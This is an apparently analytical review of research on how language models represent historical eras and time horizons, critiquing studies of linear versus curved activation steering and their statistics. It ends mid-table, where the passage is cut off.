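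### From four eras to a fitted curve

An and colleagues divided the history of English and Chinese into four eras each.

| Era | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 450–1150 | 12th century BC to 3rd century AD |
| Middle | 1150–1500 | 4th to 12th century |
| Early Modern | 1500–1700 | 13th to early 20th century |
| Modern | 1700 to the present | Early 20th century to the present |

They studied the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B, and the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model received a system prompt, called an Era Charter, that told it to answer as someone from one era. It then completed fifteen tasks, such as describing a wedding, explaining how to treat a fever, and guessing what a paper-thin object that shows faces and distant scenes might be. An and colleagues averaged the activations from these responses and subtracted the Modern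 centroid:

v_t = μ_t − μ_Modern

The tasks are the same for every era, so the subtraction should cancel much of their content. The vector for the Modern era is zero.

Because a model's imitation of Old English may be poor, they also computed vectors from authentic texts, with about 60,000 tokens of prose and 30,000 of verse per era and language. The ensemble vector is a weighted average of the two:

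v_ens = αv_t + (1 − α)v_real

To get a curve, they treated the four era vectors as anchors. Principal component analysis gives a subspace with directions U, and a spline z(t) runs through the anchors' coordinates in that subspace. The steering vector for any time t is then

v(t) = μ + U z(t)

where μ is the average of the anchors. An and colleagues give t = 1.5 as an example of a transitional period, but they do not say which date it represents. If Old English is 1 and Middle English is 2, and each number stands for the middle of its era, t = 1.5 falls around the year 1060. By their own table, that is still Old English.

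Finally, they scale the vector to a fixed share of the activation's length:

h' = h + λ‖h‖ v(t)/‖v(t)‖

This scaling discards the length of v(t), so only its direction matters. If the four eras lay on a straight line starting at Modern, the other three vectors would all point the same way and have the same effect at a given λ. The scaling also makes it difficult to return gradually to the present. On a straight path from Early Modern to Modern, v(t) gets shorter without changing direction, so halfway along, the model would still be steered toward Early Modern at full strength. On a curved path the direction changes, but the steering is equally strong however close t is to Modern.

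### The Isomap plot

An and colleagues used Isomap to plot the base Qwen model's responses, one point per response. In both languages, the points followed a bent path from Old to Modern. The researchers report that the points did not form separate clusters and take this as confirmation that time is a continuous manifold.

Isomap can place separate clusters along a line, so the order and shape of the path are weak evidence for a continuous curve. The absence of gaps would be more informative, but no Era Charter specified a date between two eras. A point between Old and Middle is therefore a response for one era that resembles responses for the other, not a response from the year 1150. The resemblance is perhaps because the model followed the charter loosely or the task left little room for period detail. A better test would plot texts with known dates, including many from around 1150 and 1500,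 and check whether they fill the gaps in chronological order.

### What the steered model writes

Steering greatly changes how the base Qwen model writes. Asked how to live a good life, the model began "Thou shalt know thySelfe firSt" with the Early Modern English vector and "In the olde tymes of yore" with the Middle English one. With the Old Chinese vector, it recommended filial piety and reverence and cited the *Book of Rites*. With the Early Modern Chinese vector, it quoted the *Vegetable Root Discourse*, a Ming-dynasty book of maxims. In one published example, the model was steered with the Old English vector and asked in English for a poem about a winter storm, but it apparently answered in Chinese, which could be a misprint or a failure of the method.

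An and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. They computed the vectors from 80% of the historical texts and tested them on the other 20%. The model generally predicted an era's texts best when steered with that era's vector. This is good evidence that the vectors capture real differences between eras and do not all point the same way, as they would if the eras lay on a single straight line from the present into the past. Clusters would also have distinct vectors, so this result does not favour a curve over clusters.

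### Discrete vectors against curves

For their main comparison, An and colleagues asked questions such as "Who are famous philosophers?" and dated the people and things named in the answers. Leakage is the share of these names that date from after the target era. Kant, for example, would count as leakage in an answer steered to the Old era. Precision is the share that date from the target era or earlier. The table gives means and standard deviations, averaged over the Old, Middle and Early Modern eras.

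| Model | Measure | Era vector | Curve | Ensemble vector | Ensemble curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | Leakage | 0.338 ± 0.357 | 0.324 ± 0.384 | 0.428 ± 0.314 | 0.260 ± 0.319 |
| | Precision | 0.362 ± 0.367 | 0.543 ± 0.411 | 0.505 ± 0.352 | 0.607 ± 0.354 |
| Qwen, tuned | Leakage | 0.370 ± 0.279 | 0.364 ± 0.246 | 0.299 ± 0.211 | 0.356 ± 0.291 |
| | Precision | 0.613 ± 0.274 | 0.535 ± 0.296 | 0.684 ± 0.264 | 0.644 ± 0.291 |
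| Llama, tuned | Leakage | 0.187 ± 0.237 | 0.316 ± 0.435 | 0.307 ± 0.289 | 0.420 ± 0.386 |
| | Precision | 0.597 ± 0.352 | 0.567 ± 0.462 | 0.559 ± 0.232 | 0.530 ± 0.371 |
| Gemma, tuned | Leakage | 0.260 ± 0.201 | 0.329 ± 0.246 | 0.331 ± 0.228 | 0.449 ± 0.320 |
| | Precision | 0.740 ± 0.201 | 0.621 ± 0.217 | 0.652 ± 0.235 | 0.518 ± 0.286 |

The best scores came from the ensemble curve on the base Qwen model, the ensemble vector on the tuned Qwen model, and the plain era vector on Llama and Gemma. The ensemble curve differs from the plain vector in both shape and data, because the ensemble adds authentic texts. Against discrete vectors built from the same data, the curves lowered leakage in three of eight comparisons and raised precision in two, both on the base Qwen model.

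The standard deviations are large. On the base Qwen model, leakage drops from 0.338 to 0.260, which is about a quarter of one standard deviation. If the answers are independent, it would take about 150 per method for this difference to reach two standard errors. About 17 per method would be enough for the gain in precision, and for the plain vector's lower leakage on Llama and Gemma. The results against the curve on Llama and Gemma are therefore statistically stronger than the drop in leakage that favours it on Qwen.

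Leakage and precision should add up to 1, because everything an answer names either comes after the target era or doesn't. They do in only two of the sixteen cases, and for the plain vector on the base Qwen model they add up to 0.70. An and colleagues do not explain this. Perhaps answers that named nothing datable scored 0 on both measures. If so, dividing each score by the sum of the two corrects for them. On the base Qwen model, the plain vector would then have a leakage of 0.48 and a precision of 0.52, and the ensemble curve would have 0.30 and 0.70. The ensemble curve would still be better, but about a quarter of its apparent gain in precision would come from having fewer answers that name nothing datable. The plain vector would still have lower leakage on Llama and Gemma.

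### Only the anchors were tested

All these scores are for the anchor eras, where steering along a curve should hardly differ from steering with separate vectors. Four anchors fit exactly into three dimensions, so if the subspace U has three dimensions, a spline through the anchors returns the original era vectors. The two methods' scores at the anchors would then differ only by chance variation in the generated text.

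A real difference must therefore come from a smaller subspace, which drops part of each vector, or from a spline that does not pass through its anchors. An and colleagues do not report the size of the subspace or the degree of the spline. They suggest that fitting the curve filters out noise in the base model's activations. That could well be true, but projecting the vectors onto one or two principal components would filter out noise too, without a curve. Huang and colleagues used a similar projection to reduce overthinking.

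None of the tables or sample answers uses an intermediate value such as t = 1.5. An and colleagues also acknowledge that the spline may smooth over abrupt changes in a language. The spline will produce a vector for t = 1.5 whether or not the model represents anything at that point.

Perplexity would be a good way to test the intermediate values. If the model has a usable state between Middle and Early Modern English, it should predict texts from around 1500 better when steered with the vector halfway along the curve between the two eras than with either era's vector. It should also predict them better than when steered with the average of the two vectors. If it doesn't, a straight path between the eras would be enough. Generated text would be harder to judge, because writers in a transitional period mixed old and new forms, such as "hath" and "has", so a text that mixes them could be historically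 accurate. If some answers were entirely in Middle English and others entirely in Early Modern English, that would suggest the model is switching between two states.

### Era, spelling and style

The era vectors encode style as well as time. Old, Middle and Early Modern English differ in spelling, grammar and vocabulary, and each is more like its neighbours than like distant eras. A model that had learned only the styles of the four eras, and not their dates, could still have its centroids in chronological order.

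To separate style from knowledge, An and colleagues collected sentences with the same meaning in each era's style. For example, "Time waits for no one" becomes "Tyme abideth noon, it passeth as a streem" in Middle English. They took the leading principal components of the differences as a style subspace, and removed that part of each era vector:

v_cog = v − proj_style(v)

They designed questions for this purpose that explicitly asked for modern prose about the present day, such as how doctors treat diseases now. On the base Qwen model, removing style lowered the ensemble curve's leakage slightly, from 0.193 to 0.169, and raised its precision from 0.707 to 0.747. The plain vector's leakage hardly changed (0.290 to 0.299). On Gemma, leakage rose for all four methods, most for the ensemble vector (0.211 to 0.312).

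Most of these changes are too small to rank the methods, given standard deviations of around 0.2, but they suggest that the vectors hold information about an era's knowledge as well as its style. However, a few components from short sentence pairs are unlikely to capture all differences in spelling and vocabulary. For the Old era, removing these components noticeably increased leakage, and An and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of when a text was written is tied to how it was written. Repeating the analysis on historical texts translated into present-day English would show whether the eras stay in order without their original spelling.

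### Transfer between English and Chinese

An and colleagues also argue that English and Chinese share the same curve. They looked for the rotation R that best maps the era vectors of one language onto those of the other:

minimise Σ‖v_target(t) − R v_source(t)‖²

They then steered prompts in one language with rotated vectors from the other. On the base Qwen model, the plain vector did much worse than the ensemble curve, with leakage of 0.701 against 0.196 and precision of 0.146 against 0.371. On Llama, the ensemble curve had higher precision than the plain vector (0.512 against 0.320) but slightly higher leakage. On Gemma, the plain vector was better on both measures.

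A rotation can succeed even if the eras are separate clusters rather than points on a curve. Suppose the four eras are equidistant clusters in both languages. In each language, the three vectors from Modern to the other eras have equal lengths and meet at 60 degrees, so a rotation can align their directions perfectly across languages. The test is also partly circular because R is fitted to the target language's own vectors. A better fit brings a rotated English vector closer to the Chinese vector for the same era, so its success is weaker evidence of transfer.

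The unrotated vectors can change the language of the output as well as its era. When An and colleagues asked in Chinese for a poem about a snowstorm and added the Old English vector, the model answered in Old English. A vector that meant only "long ago" should have produced Classical Chinese. An and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model has a strong joint representation of time and language. That seems right, but the result weakens the case for a time axis shared by both languages. The scores for unrotated vectors are also hard to interpret, because the text describes them as transfer between languages, while the example in a table caption pairs an English vector with an English prompt.

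### Does instruction tuning cluster the eras?

An and colleagues suggest that the curve helped only the base model because instruction tuning may cluster temporal concepts, so that fitting a curve adds little. They also suggest that strong tuning "linearizes" the activations and makes time more discrete. These are different ideas, since a straight line is a graded code and clusters are a categorical one. Neither follows from the steering scores, which do not measure how the activations are arranged.

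Qwen is also the only model they tested in both versions, and the difference has a simpler explanation. Tuned models are better at following instructions, so their responses to an Era Charter are probably more consistent. Their era vectors would then contain less noise, and projecting them onto a subspace would help less, even if the eras were arranged in the same way.

Tiblias and colleagues provide more direct evidence, though for years within one century. They compared base and tuned models on questions about events between 1900 and 2000, and scored how well the activations fit a half circle or a set of clusters, where a higher score means a better fit.

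| Model | Half circle, base | Half circle, tuned | Clusters, base | Clusters, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.673 | 1.985 | 0.804 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.833 | 1.871 | 0.796 | 0.768 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.592 | 1.890 | 0.642 | 0.620 |

Tuning improved the fit to a half circle and slightly worsened the fit to clusters, the opposite of what An and colleagues suggest. The cluster score is biased against concepts with many values, but this affects a model equally before and after tuning. Across all their tasks, Tiblias and colleagues found that tuning did not substantially change the best-fitting shape, and that its effects depended on the task and model.

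The effect of tuning on clustering may differ between model families. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) measured how well activations separate by emotion using the silhouette score, which is near 1 when points are much closer to their own group than to any other and near 0 when the groups overlap. Tuning raised the score from 0.044 to 0.091 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but lowered it from 0.089 to 0.038 in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. All four values are close to 0, so none of the models has clearly separate emotion clusters. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), tuning sharpened distinctions already present in base models and compressed them into fewer dimensions. This could make eras easier to tell apart without removing the intermediate representations between them.

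A proper test would give the base and tuned versions of a model the same dated texts, spread evenly over several centuries, and check whether tuning opens gaps at the boundaries between eras. The texts must be identical because a tuned model represents its own writing differently from other text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that when a tuned model reads other text, its activations stay close to the base model's in direction and shape. When it generates text itself, they rotate into new directions but largely keep their shape. An and colleagues built their plain era vectors from each model's own responses, so differences between the two Qwen models could partly reflect this rotation.

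### Other work on steering by period

Shin, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *TARDIS*, ran the kind of intermediate test that the era study lacks, over spans of a few years. They worked with small models that classify texts, such as tweets by Democrats and Republicans from 2015 to 2020. Language and politics change, so a model trained on one year's tweets does worse on another's. To correct for this, they added the difference between the two years' average activations. For a year in between, they scaled the vector for the whole period:

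v(t → t+j) = (j/d) v(t → t+d)

where d is the length of the period and j is the number of years since its start. The scaled vectors improved accuracy about as much as vectors computed from the intermediate years themselves, so a straight path was good enough here.

This does not show that the models represent time as graded. The proportions of the two parties also changed from year to year, and Shin and colleagues found that the method helps by correcting for such changes. A vector that only made one party more likely could also work for the intermediate years. In a newspaper article task where the proportions were constant, the best setting moved activations away from the target year and towards the training year.

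Interpolation also works on a model's weights. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) trained one copy of a model on the first year of a period and another on the last, then averaged the changes to their weights. The averaged model did better on the years between, by nearly eight points on the political task. For news, the best mixture of the January and December models contained more of the January model for early months and more of the December model for late ones. This shows that language changes gradually over time, but not what a single model's activations look like.

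A single vector can steer a model to a particular year, without a curve. In *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025) made vectors for Llama 2 models from short phrases such as "the year is 2022". When asked for the current prime minister of Japan, the 7-billion-parameter model named Yoshihide Suga, but with the 2022 vector it correctly named Fumio Kishida. Steering improved scores by up to 44% compared with asking the question without a year, and by up to 16% compared with stating the year in the question.

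*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (Govindan, Pagnucco and Song, 2026), a later study by the same team, examines individual features in three small models. In Gemma 2 2B, some features respond to people, places and events from particular years, and their ranges overlap to cover 2015 to 2024. The team calls them "continuous temporal anchors". The pattern was weaker in LLaMA 3.2 1B. The Gemma features resemble the overlapping features for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but their ranges may overlap for another reason. One feature responds to the coronavirus pandemic, and a feature for an event that lasted several years can span those years without being part of a time scale.

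Leakage is also a lenient measure of how well a model represents the past. A model can avoid naming Kant and still write nothing that a reader of the time would find believable. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu et al., 2026) compared models' answers with real English-language texts from 1831 to 1930 and with plausible wrong answers. No model was fully convincing. Models trained only on historical texts did best when scored by the likelihood they gave to the right answers, but commercial models did better when writing their own answers. TypewriterLM, described in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick et al., 2026), is a historical model trained on texts from before 1913. Its writing could serve as a standard for modern models steered to the same period.

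Four anchors are very few for comparing a curve with straight lines. Gupta and Shenk used ten anchors for time horizons and found that straight and curved steering barely differed in most of their models.

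## Time horizons from one day to five hundred years

A time horizon is how far into the future a text or decision extends, whether to this afternoon or to the next century. Horizons are better suited than historical eras to comparing straight-line steering with steering along a curve, because a few words can change a sentence's horizon without changing its grammar or spelling conventions.

Gupta and Shenk studied time horizons in seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They conclude that the models represent horizons on a logarithmic scale, and that steering along a straight line works as well as steering along a curve. Their tables give good evidence that the models represent the horizons in order, but much weaker evidence for the logarithmic scale and for straight-line steering.

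### Ten horizons along one direction

Gupta and Shenk used two sets of prompts. One has 500 scenarios, each with ten endings that range from "tomorrow" to "in five hundred years", with horizons of a week, a month, half a year, and one, five, ten, fifty and a hundred years in between. The ten centroids come from this set.

The other set has only short and long horizons. With explicit cues, the two versions of a sentence differ in one phrase. For example, a household should put money into emergency savings either "this afternoon" or "in five years". With implicit cues, there are no time words, so the reader has to infer the horizon from the activity, such as covering seasonal utility costs (short) or developing an estate plan (long).

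At each layer, Gupta and Shenk trained a linear probe to distinguish short from long horizons and took the probe's direction d. They then projected the ten centroids onto it and fitted

μ_k · d = a log(t_k) + b

where t_k is the horizon in days. Averaged over layers, R² ranged from 0.905 in Pythia-12B to 0.954 in Qwen3-14B.

The probe's labels contain no such scale. The explicit training prompts included four of the ten endings, from "next year" to "in fifty years", and all four had the label "long". The order of the longer horizons must therefore come from the models' activations. However, the fit does not show how the centroids are arranged in the directions perpendicular to d.

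### Is the scale logarithmic?

Gupta and Shenk compared the logarithmic formula with four others:

- **Rank:** the ten horizons are equally spaced, whatever their length.
- **Power law:** position is proportional to t^α, plus a constant.
- **Two pieces:** position follows the logarithm, but with a different slope above some horizon.
- **Sigmoid:** position is an S-shaped function of the logarithm, so it levels off at both ends.

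The paper scores each formula by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The table shows each rival formula's AIC minus that of the logarithmic formula, so a positive number means the logarithmic formula did better. The paper treats a difference of more than 6 in either direction as decisive and anything smaller as inconclusive.

| Model | Mean R², logarithm | Rank | Power law | Two pieces | Sigmoid |
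|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.923 | +3.4 | +2.0 | −12.7 | −9.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.944 | +2.8 | +2.0 | −12.6 | −9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.936 | +3.7 | +2.0 | −14.7 | −10.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.954 | +2.6 | +2.0 | −10.7 | −8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | +4.8 | +2.0 | −19.4 | −13.0 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.921 | +3.4 | +2.0 | −19.4 | −7.9 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.905 | +3.0 | +2.0 | −19.6 | −9.1 |

Gupta and Shenk take the comparison with rank as evidence that the models represent the length of a horizon and not only its place in the order. But all seven differences are in the inconclusive range. The logarithm fit better than rank in 97% of individual layers, but the layers of a model all process the same prompts, so these results are not independent. The two formulas are almost impossible to tell apart with these ten horizons, which are nearly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so that their ranks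 and the logarithms of their lengths have a correlation of 0.995. Unevenly spaced horizons, such as one, two, three and four days followed by fifty and a hundred years, would separate the formulas much better.

The power law's +2.0 is the penalty for its extra parameter. When α is close to 0, t^α is approximately 1 + α log t, so the power law can closely match the logarithm, and the fitted exponents shrank towards 0.

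The two-piece and sigmoid formulas beat the logarithm decisively in every model. Gupta and Shenk set them aside because they extend the logarithmic formula rather than contradict it, and call the logarithm the best-justified choice given its simplicity. But the AIC already penalizes extra parameters. A better objection is that ten points are very few for a formula with four parameters. The usual small-sample correction would add 11 to each difference in the last two columns. The sigmoid's advantage would then be inconclusive in every model, but the two-piece formula would still be decisively better in Llama, Gemma and Pythia.

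The extra parameters mostly capture a flattening at horizons of several centuries. This could be a real property of the models, which were probably trained on much less text about events five centuries away than about next year. It could also come from the probe, which was not trained to distinguish one long horizon from another.

There is other evidence that models compress time. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked twelve models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. They compared the ratings with a distance that measures each year by how far it is from 2025. For two years i and j on the same side of 2025, it is

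d(i, j) = |log|2025 − i| − log|2025 − j||

By this measure, 2005 and 2015 are 0.69 apart, while 1805 and 1815 are only 0.05 apart. In most models, this measure predicted the ratings better than the logarithm of the year itself or the number of digits that differ. When the prompts called the same figures "numbers" instead of "years", the plain logarithm predicted the ratings best in most models.

Li and colleagues fixed the reference year at 2025 instead of fitting it, because a year's meaning as a date is mixed up with its digits. Five models had a fairly clear point of greatest sensitivity, which fell between 2010 and 2024. Modell and colleagues found a similar scale in GPT-2's activations, counting back from 2019. These results fit well with the horizon results, since "in five years" also describes a distance from the present. The evidence for some kind of compression is therefore good,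 though the ten horizons cannot establish an exact formula.

### A winding path

Gupta and Shenk describe the path through the ten centroids as nearly straight in the middle layers. They write that its tortuosity starts above 1.5 and falls towards 1. The averages in their table are much higher, at 4.0 to 6.2 for the first third of the layers, 3.3 to 4.8 for the middle third and 3.7 to 5.0 for the last third.

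For comparison, a half circle has a tortuosity of 1.57. The tortuosity would be 3 if each of the nine steps were perpendicular to all the others, and 9 if the ten centroids were all equally far from one another. The measured paths therefore wind more than a path whose steps are all perpendicular to one another. Noise is unlikely to explain this, because each centroid averages hundreds of prompts and the same scenarios appear at every horizon.

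The wording may explain much of the path's crookedness. From five years onwards, the endings alternate between a number of years ("in five years", "in fifty years", "in five hundred years") and a single noun ("in a decade", "in a century"). If the horizons lay one step apart along a straight line, but the wording pushed every second centroid three steps to the side, the path would zigzag with a tortuosity of about 3, while its projection onto the line would stay perfectly regular. A very crooked path can therefore still have a good logarithmic fit. An easy test would be to replace "in a decade" with "in ten years" and "in a century" with "in a hundred years".

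The steps along the path also seem uneven. With explicit cues, the isometry coefficient averaged 0.81 in Gemma2-2B but only 0.18 in Qwen3-4B. These measurements show that one direction leaves out much of the difference between the centroids, but they do not favour a smooth curve over a straight line, because the path zigzags.

### Two tests that disagree

Gupta and Shenk also checked whether individual activations form separate groups. They projected the activations for short and long prompts onto the probe's direction and applied two tests for a second peak. Hartigan's dip test rejected a single peak at every layer of every model, with a dip of about 0.08 to 0.10 for explicit cues and 0.05 to 0.06 for implicit ones. But the bimodality coefficient never exceeded 0.23, and values below the conventional threshold of 5/9 suggest a single peak.

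According to the paper, the two groups have different averages, but each is so spread out that they merge into one peak with a shoulder. The paper describes this as the clearest evidence of a smooth transition from short horizons to long ones.

This explanation conflicts with another number in the same paragraph. Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, is around 5. Two equally large normal distributions that far apart barely overlap, and a boundary halfway between them would classify 99.4% of cases correctly, which closely matches the probes' peak accuracy of 98.8 to 99.5%. Together they would have a dip of about 0.07 and a bimodality coefficient of 0.66. The dip test is therefore consistent with a Cohen's d of 5, but the published bimodality coefficient is not.

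The Binder cumulant suggests that the bimodality coefficient is wrong. Physicists use this cumulant to detect phase transitions, and it equals 1 − κ/3, where κ is the kurtosis. For explicit cues it peaked at 0.53 to 0.57, so κ must have been between 1.29 and 1.41. The bimodality coefficient is at least 1/κ, so at those layers it should have been at least 0.71.

The error plausibly comes from entering the wrong form of kurtosis. Software often reports excess kurtosis, which is κ − 3, and the usual formula for the coefficient adds the 3 back. If someone enters κ itself, the denominator becomes κ + 3 and the result is about 1/4.35, or 0.23, which matches the maximum that Gupta and Shenk report.

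The activations therefore probably form two clear groups. This isn't evidence for a categorical code, though, because the prompts had hardly any horizons between about a week and a year. The prompts with ten graded endings would be more informative, particularly the individual activations for "next month" and "in six months".

### Straight and curved steering

Gupta and Shenk compared the two kinds of steering by moving activations from short to long time horizons along a straight line and along a spline. They scored each path by an energy that is low when the resulting outputs resemble natural ones. They made 14 comparisons, one for each combination of model and cue type.

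In nine of them, the energies of the two paths never differed by more than 0.0005 at any layer. Gupta and Shenk list the other five as exceptions:

| Model | Cues | Largest difference | Path with lower energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Implicit | 0.248 | Curve |
| Qwen3-4B | Explicit | 0.0088 | Curve |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Explicit | 0.0019 | Curve |
| Qwen3-4B | Implicit | 0.00088 | Line |
| Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 0.00025 | Line |

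The last of these is also below 0.0005, so the paths were practically tied in ten comparisons. Gupta and Shenk conclude that linear steering should be the default for time horizons.

Whether the tie means that the paths are equivalent depends on what the energy measures. The output here was a probability that the horizon is long, not the model's text. The probe at the last layer computed this probability after the steered activation had passed through the remaining layers. Steering typically raised it from 0.017 to 1.00 with explicit cues and from 0.057 to 0.97 with implicit ones, so the tie is not due to an output that barely moved.

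The probe outputs a single number, and any continuous change from 0.017 to 1.00 passes through all the values in between. One path might take the model through "next month" and "in five years", while another takes it through activations that correspond to no horizon, and the probe could still produce the same probabilities for both. It therefore could not detect an advantage of the curve at intermediate horizons. That would require a readout that distinguishes all ten horizons, or reading what the steered model writes.

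The output also switches quickly, so the two paths can differ at only a few points. When Gupta and Shenk increased the steering strength from 0 to 1, the probability followed an S-shaped curve almost perfectly. For steering in the last quarter of the layers with explicit cues, the typical curve rises from 10% to 90% over only 13% of that range. Outside that stretch, both paths give nearly the same answer.

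As a control, Gupta and Shenk applied the probe at the layer where they steered, without running the rest of the model. The energies were about 10,000 times smaller than in the main comparison, and the two paths differed by about 0.0000001. They reject this version because a linear probe can only detect movement along its own direction. The main comparison is more meaningful because it runs the remaining layers, which can respond to movement in other directions. But its final readout is still a linear probe with two answers, so the same objection partly applies.

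The curve may have been nearly straight. According to the paper's description of its data, the steering experiments used the short and long prompts, not the ten graded horizons. If the spline ran only through the two centroids of those prompts, it would be a straight line, and near-ties would be expected. The exceptions, however, suggest that the paths were not always identical.

The Gemma2-2B result with implicit cues is not convincing evidence for the curve either. Before any steering, the readout already put the probability of a long horizon at 0.93, so there was hardly any transition from short to long to compare. Gemma also labelled only 70% of these prompts correctly as short or long when asked.

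Gupta and Shenk also tested whether the models use the direction between short and long horizons. They took an activation from a short-horizon prompt and changed only its position along that direction to match a long-horizon prompt. This changed the output in six models, but the effect was close to zero in Llama-3.1-8B. Either Llama represents horizons along a different direction, or the experiment had a technical fault, and they recommend repeating it. The attention heads whose outputs best revealed the horizon were almost never the ones that most affected the model's output. This is another reason not to infer that a model uses information just because a probe can detect it.

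### Making a model more patient

Two other studies from 2026 steered a model's preferences about time and looked at its answers. Justin Shenk co-authored both, so the three studies are not fully independent.

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built a steering vector for Qwen3-32B using 400 questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer. For example, a question about what to consider when planning an initiative has the answers "What we can deliver in the next 30 days" and "What position we want in 10 years". The steering vector is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer. They scaled it to length 1 and added it at strengths from −128 to 128. At the largest strengths, the added vector is 36 to 63% as long as a typical activation, depending on the layer.

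On 100 new questions, the model chose the long-term answer 77% of the time without steering. Steering at layer 44 lowered that share to 34% at strength −128 and raised it to 93% at strength 128. Random vectors of the same length as the steering vector and perpendicular to it changed the share by at most 5.6 percentage points.

They then offered the model a choice between some money now and a larger amount after a delay of between one hour and ten years. The later amount was 1 to 100 times the earlier one. To summarise the answers for each delay, Mráz and Shenk calculated an indifference multiplier, the ratio at which waiting becomes as attractive as taking the money now. For this range of ratios, their formula reduces to

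m = 100^A

where A is the share of "now" answers, averaged over the ratios on a logarithmic scale. A model that never waits has an m of 100, and one that always waits has an m of 1.

| Strength at layer 40 | Average m | Chose to wait |
|---|---|---|
| −128 | 8.34 | 36% |
| 0 | 2.67 | 55% |
| 128 | 1.12 | 80% |

Steering had the largest effect when delays were long. With a ten-year delay, the model steered towards the short term always chose the immediate payment, even when the later one was 100 times as large. When steered towards the long term, it chose the later payment even when that was less than twice as large. The steering vector came from questions about plans and priorities, so these results are good evidence that it captures something general about time preference.

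The experiment doesn't show whether the vector can select a particular horizon. Each answer is a choice between now and later, and m is an average over many such choices. An m of 10 could mean that the model switches from "now" to "later" when the ratio reaches 10, or that it answers "now" half the time at every ratio. The detailed results favour a shifting threshold, because steering towards the short term expanded the range of ratios and delays at which the model took the money now. But steering along any direction that makes the model more patient can shift a threshold smoothly, even if the model doesn't represent "five years" as a point between one year and ten.

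Mráz and Shenk also steered the model on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a model plans multi-day trips within a budget. Over 180 requests, moderate steering towards the long term raised the share of commonsense checks that the plans passed. Steering towards the short term lowered it, as did the strongest steering towards the long term. They consider this weaker evidence than the money experiment because they do not know which checks changed. Long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and less urgent than short-term ones, so those differences could explain the better planning. They did not test whether asking the model to think further ahead would have the same effect.

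### From an ordered horizon to a choice between two options

The other study, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026), traces how Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 turns a graded time horizon into a two-way choice. In a typical prompt, the head of a household chooses between $20,000 in six months and $500,000 in ten years, and must pick the option with the greatest benefit for a stated horizon. The horizons ranged from one second to five centuries, and some prompts stated none.

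Rios-Sialer and colleagues projected the activations from 4,588 prompts onto their principal components. At the token that ends the user's message, the activations were ordered by time horizon along the first component, but prompts that led to different choices overlapped. Three tokens later, just before the model's reply, the activations had separated into two bands, one for each choice, and were still ordered by horizon within each band. The outputs of the attention layers changed in the same way over these tokens, which suggests that attention turns the horizon into a choice.

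As in the example of age and voting, a sharp answer comes from a continuous variable. An ordered scale of time is visible a few tokens before the last ones, but someone who looked only at the last tokens might conclude that the model has two categories of time.

Two other claims about the geometry are weaker. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that the direction for horizons flips between positions in the prompt, with short horizons at the negative end in some plots and the positive end in others. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so if they analyzed each position separately, a flip between plots means nothing. They also describe the geometry as non-linear because the points form curves in two-dimensional plots. They acknowledge that projections can distort shapes and that they did not test this one. The horseshoe effect could produce the same curves.

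When the stated horizon was between one and five years, only the six-month option could pay out in time, but the model chose the ten-year option 47 to 53% of the time. This near-even split arose mostly because the model chose whichever option came first, not because it was undecided. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues swapped the order of the options, the model almost always changed its answer. For horizons of six months and ten years, the order made no difference.

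The original Qwen3-4B, the model this one was developed from, shifts its choices more gradually as the horizon grows, although it is wrong even more often. Further training seems to have made the choices more categorical, while the tuned model's activations still keep the horizons in order. Abrupt changes in output need not mean that the activations have formed clusters, which is a reason to be cautious about the suggestion that instruction tuning clusters historical eras.

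Rios-Sialer and colleagues also steered the model, using a probe trained on short-term and long-term answers that contained no time words. The probe was most accurate at layer 26 (99.2%), but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. The table shows how the average log-probability of long-term answers, minus that of short-term answers, changed with steering strength at layer 22.

| Strength | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
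|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in log-probability | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 1.17 | 1.39 |

Each increase of 10 in steering strength adds 0.22 to 0.26, close to the constant increase that Bigelow and colleagues' account predicts for steering along one direction. At a strength of 60 the text became incoherent, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that the straight vector had moved the activations too far from a curved manifold. That is possible, but too much steering also makes text incoherent when the representation is a straight line, and the nearly constant increases up to a strength of 50 give no evidence of a curve.

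None of the three studies steered a model to a chosen intermediate horizon. One could steer a model to a two-year horizon on the household prompt and check whether it picks the six-month option whichever option is listed first. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 is unsuitable because it fails this test even when the prompt states the horizon. Of the 30 models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared, only commercial ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time, and outside researchers cannot steer their activations.

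## When straight-line steering misses intermediate states

Suppose a concept has four ordered values whose centroids lie on a half circle of radius 1:

A = (1, 0), B = (0.5, 0.866), C = (−0.5, 0.866), D = (−1, 0)

Linear steering from A to D moves an activation along the horizontal axis. The table gives its distance from each centroid on the way.

| Share of the path covered | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
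| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.73 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.32 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
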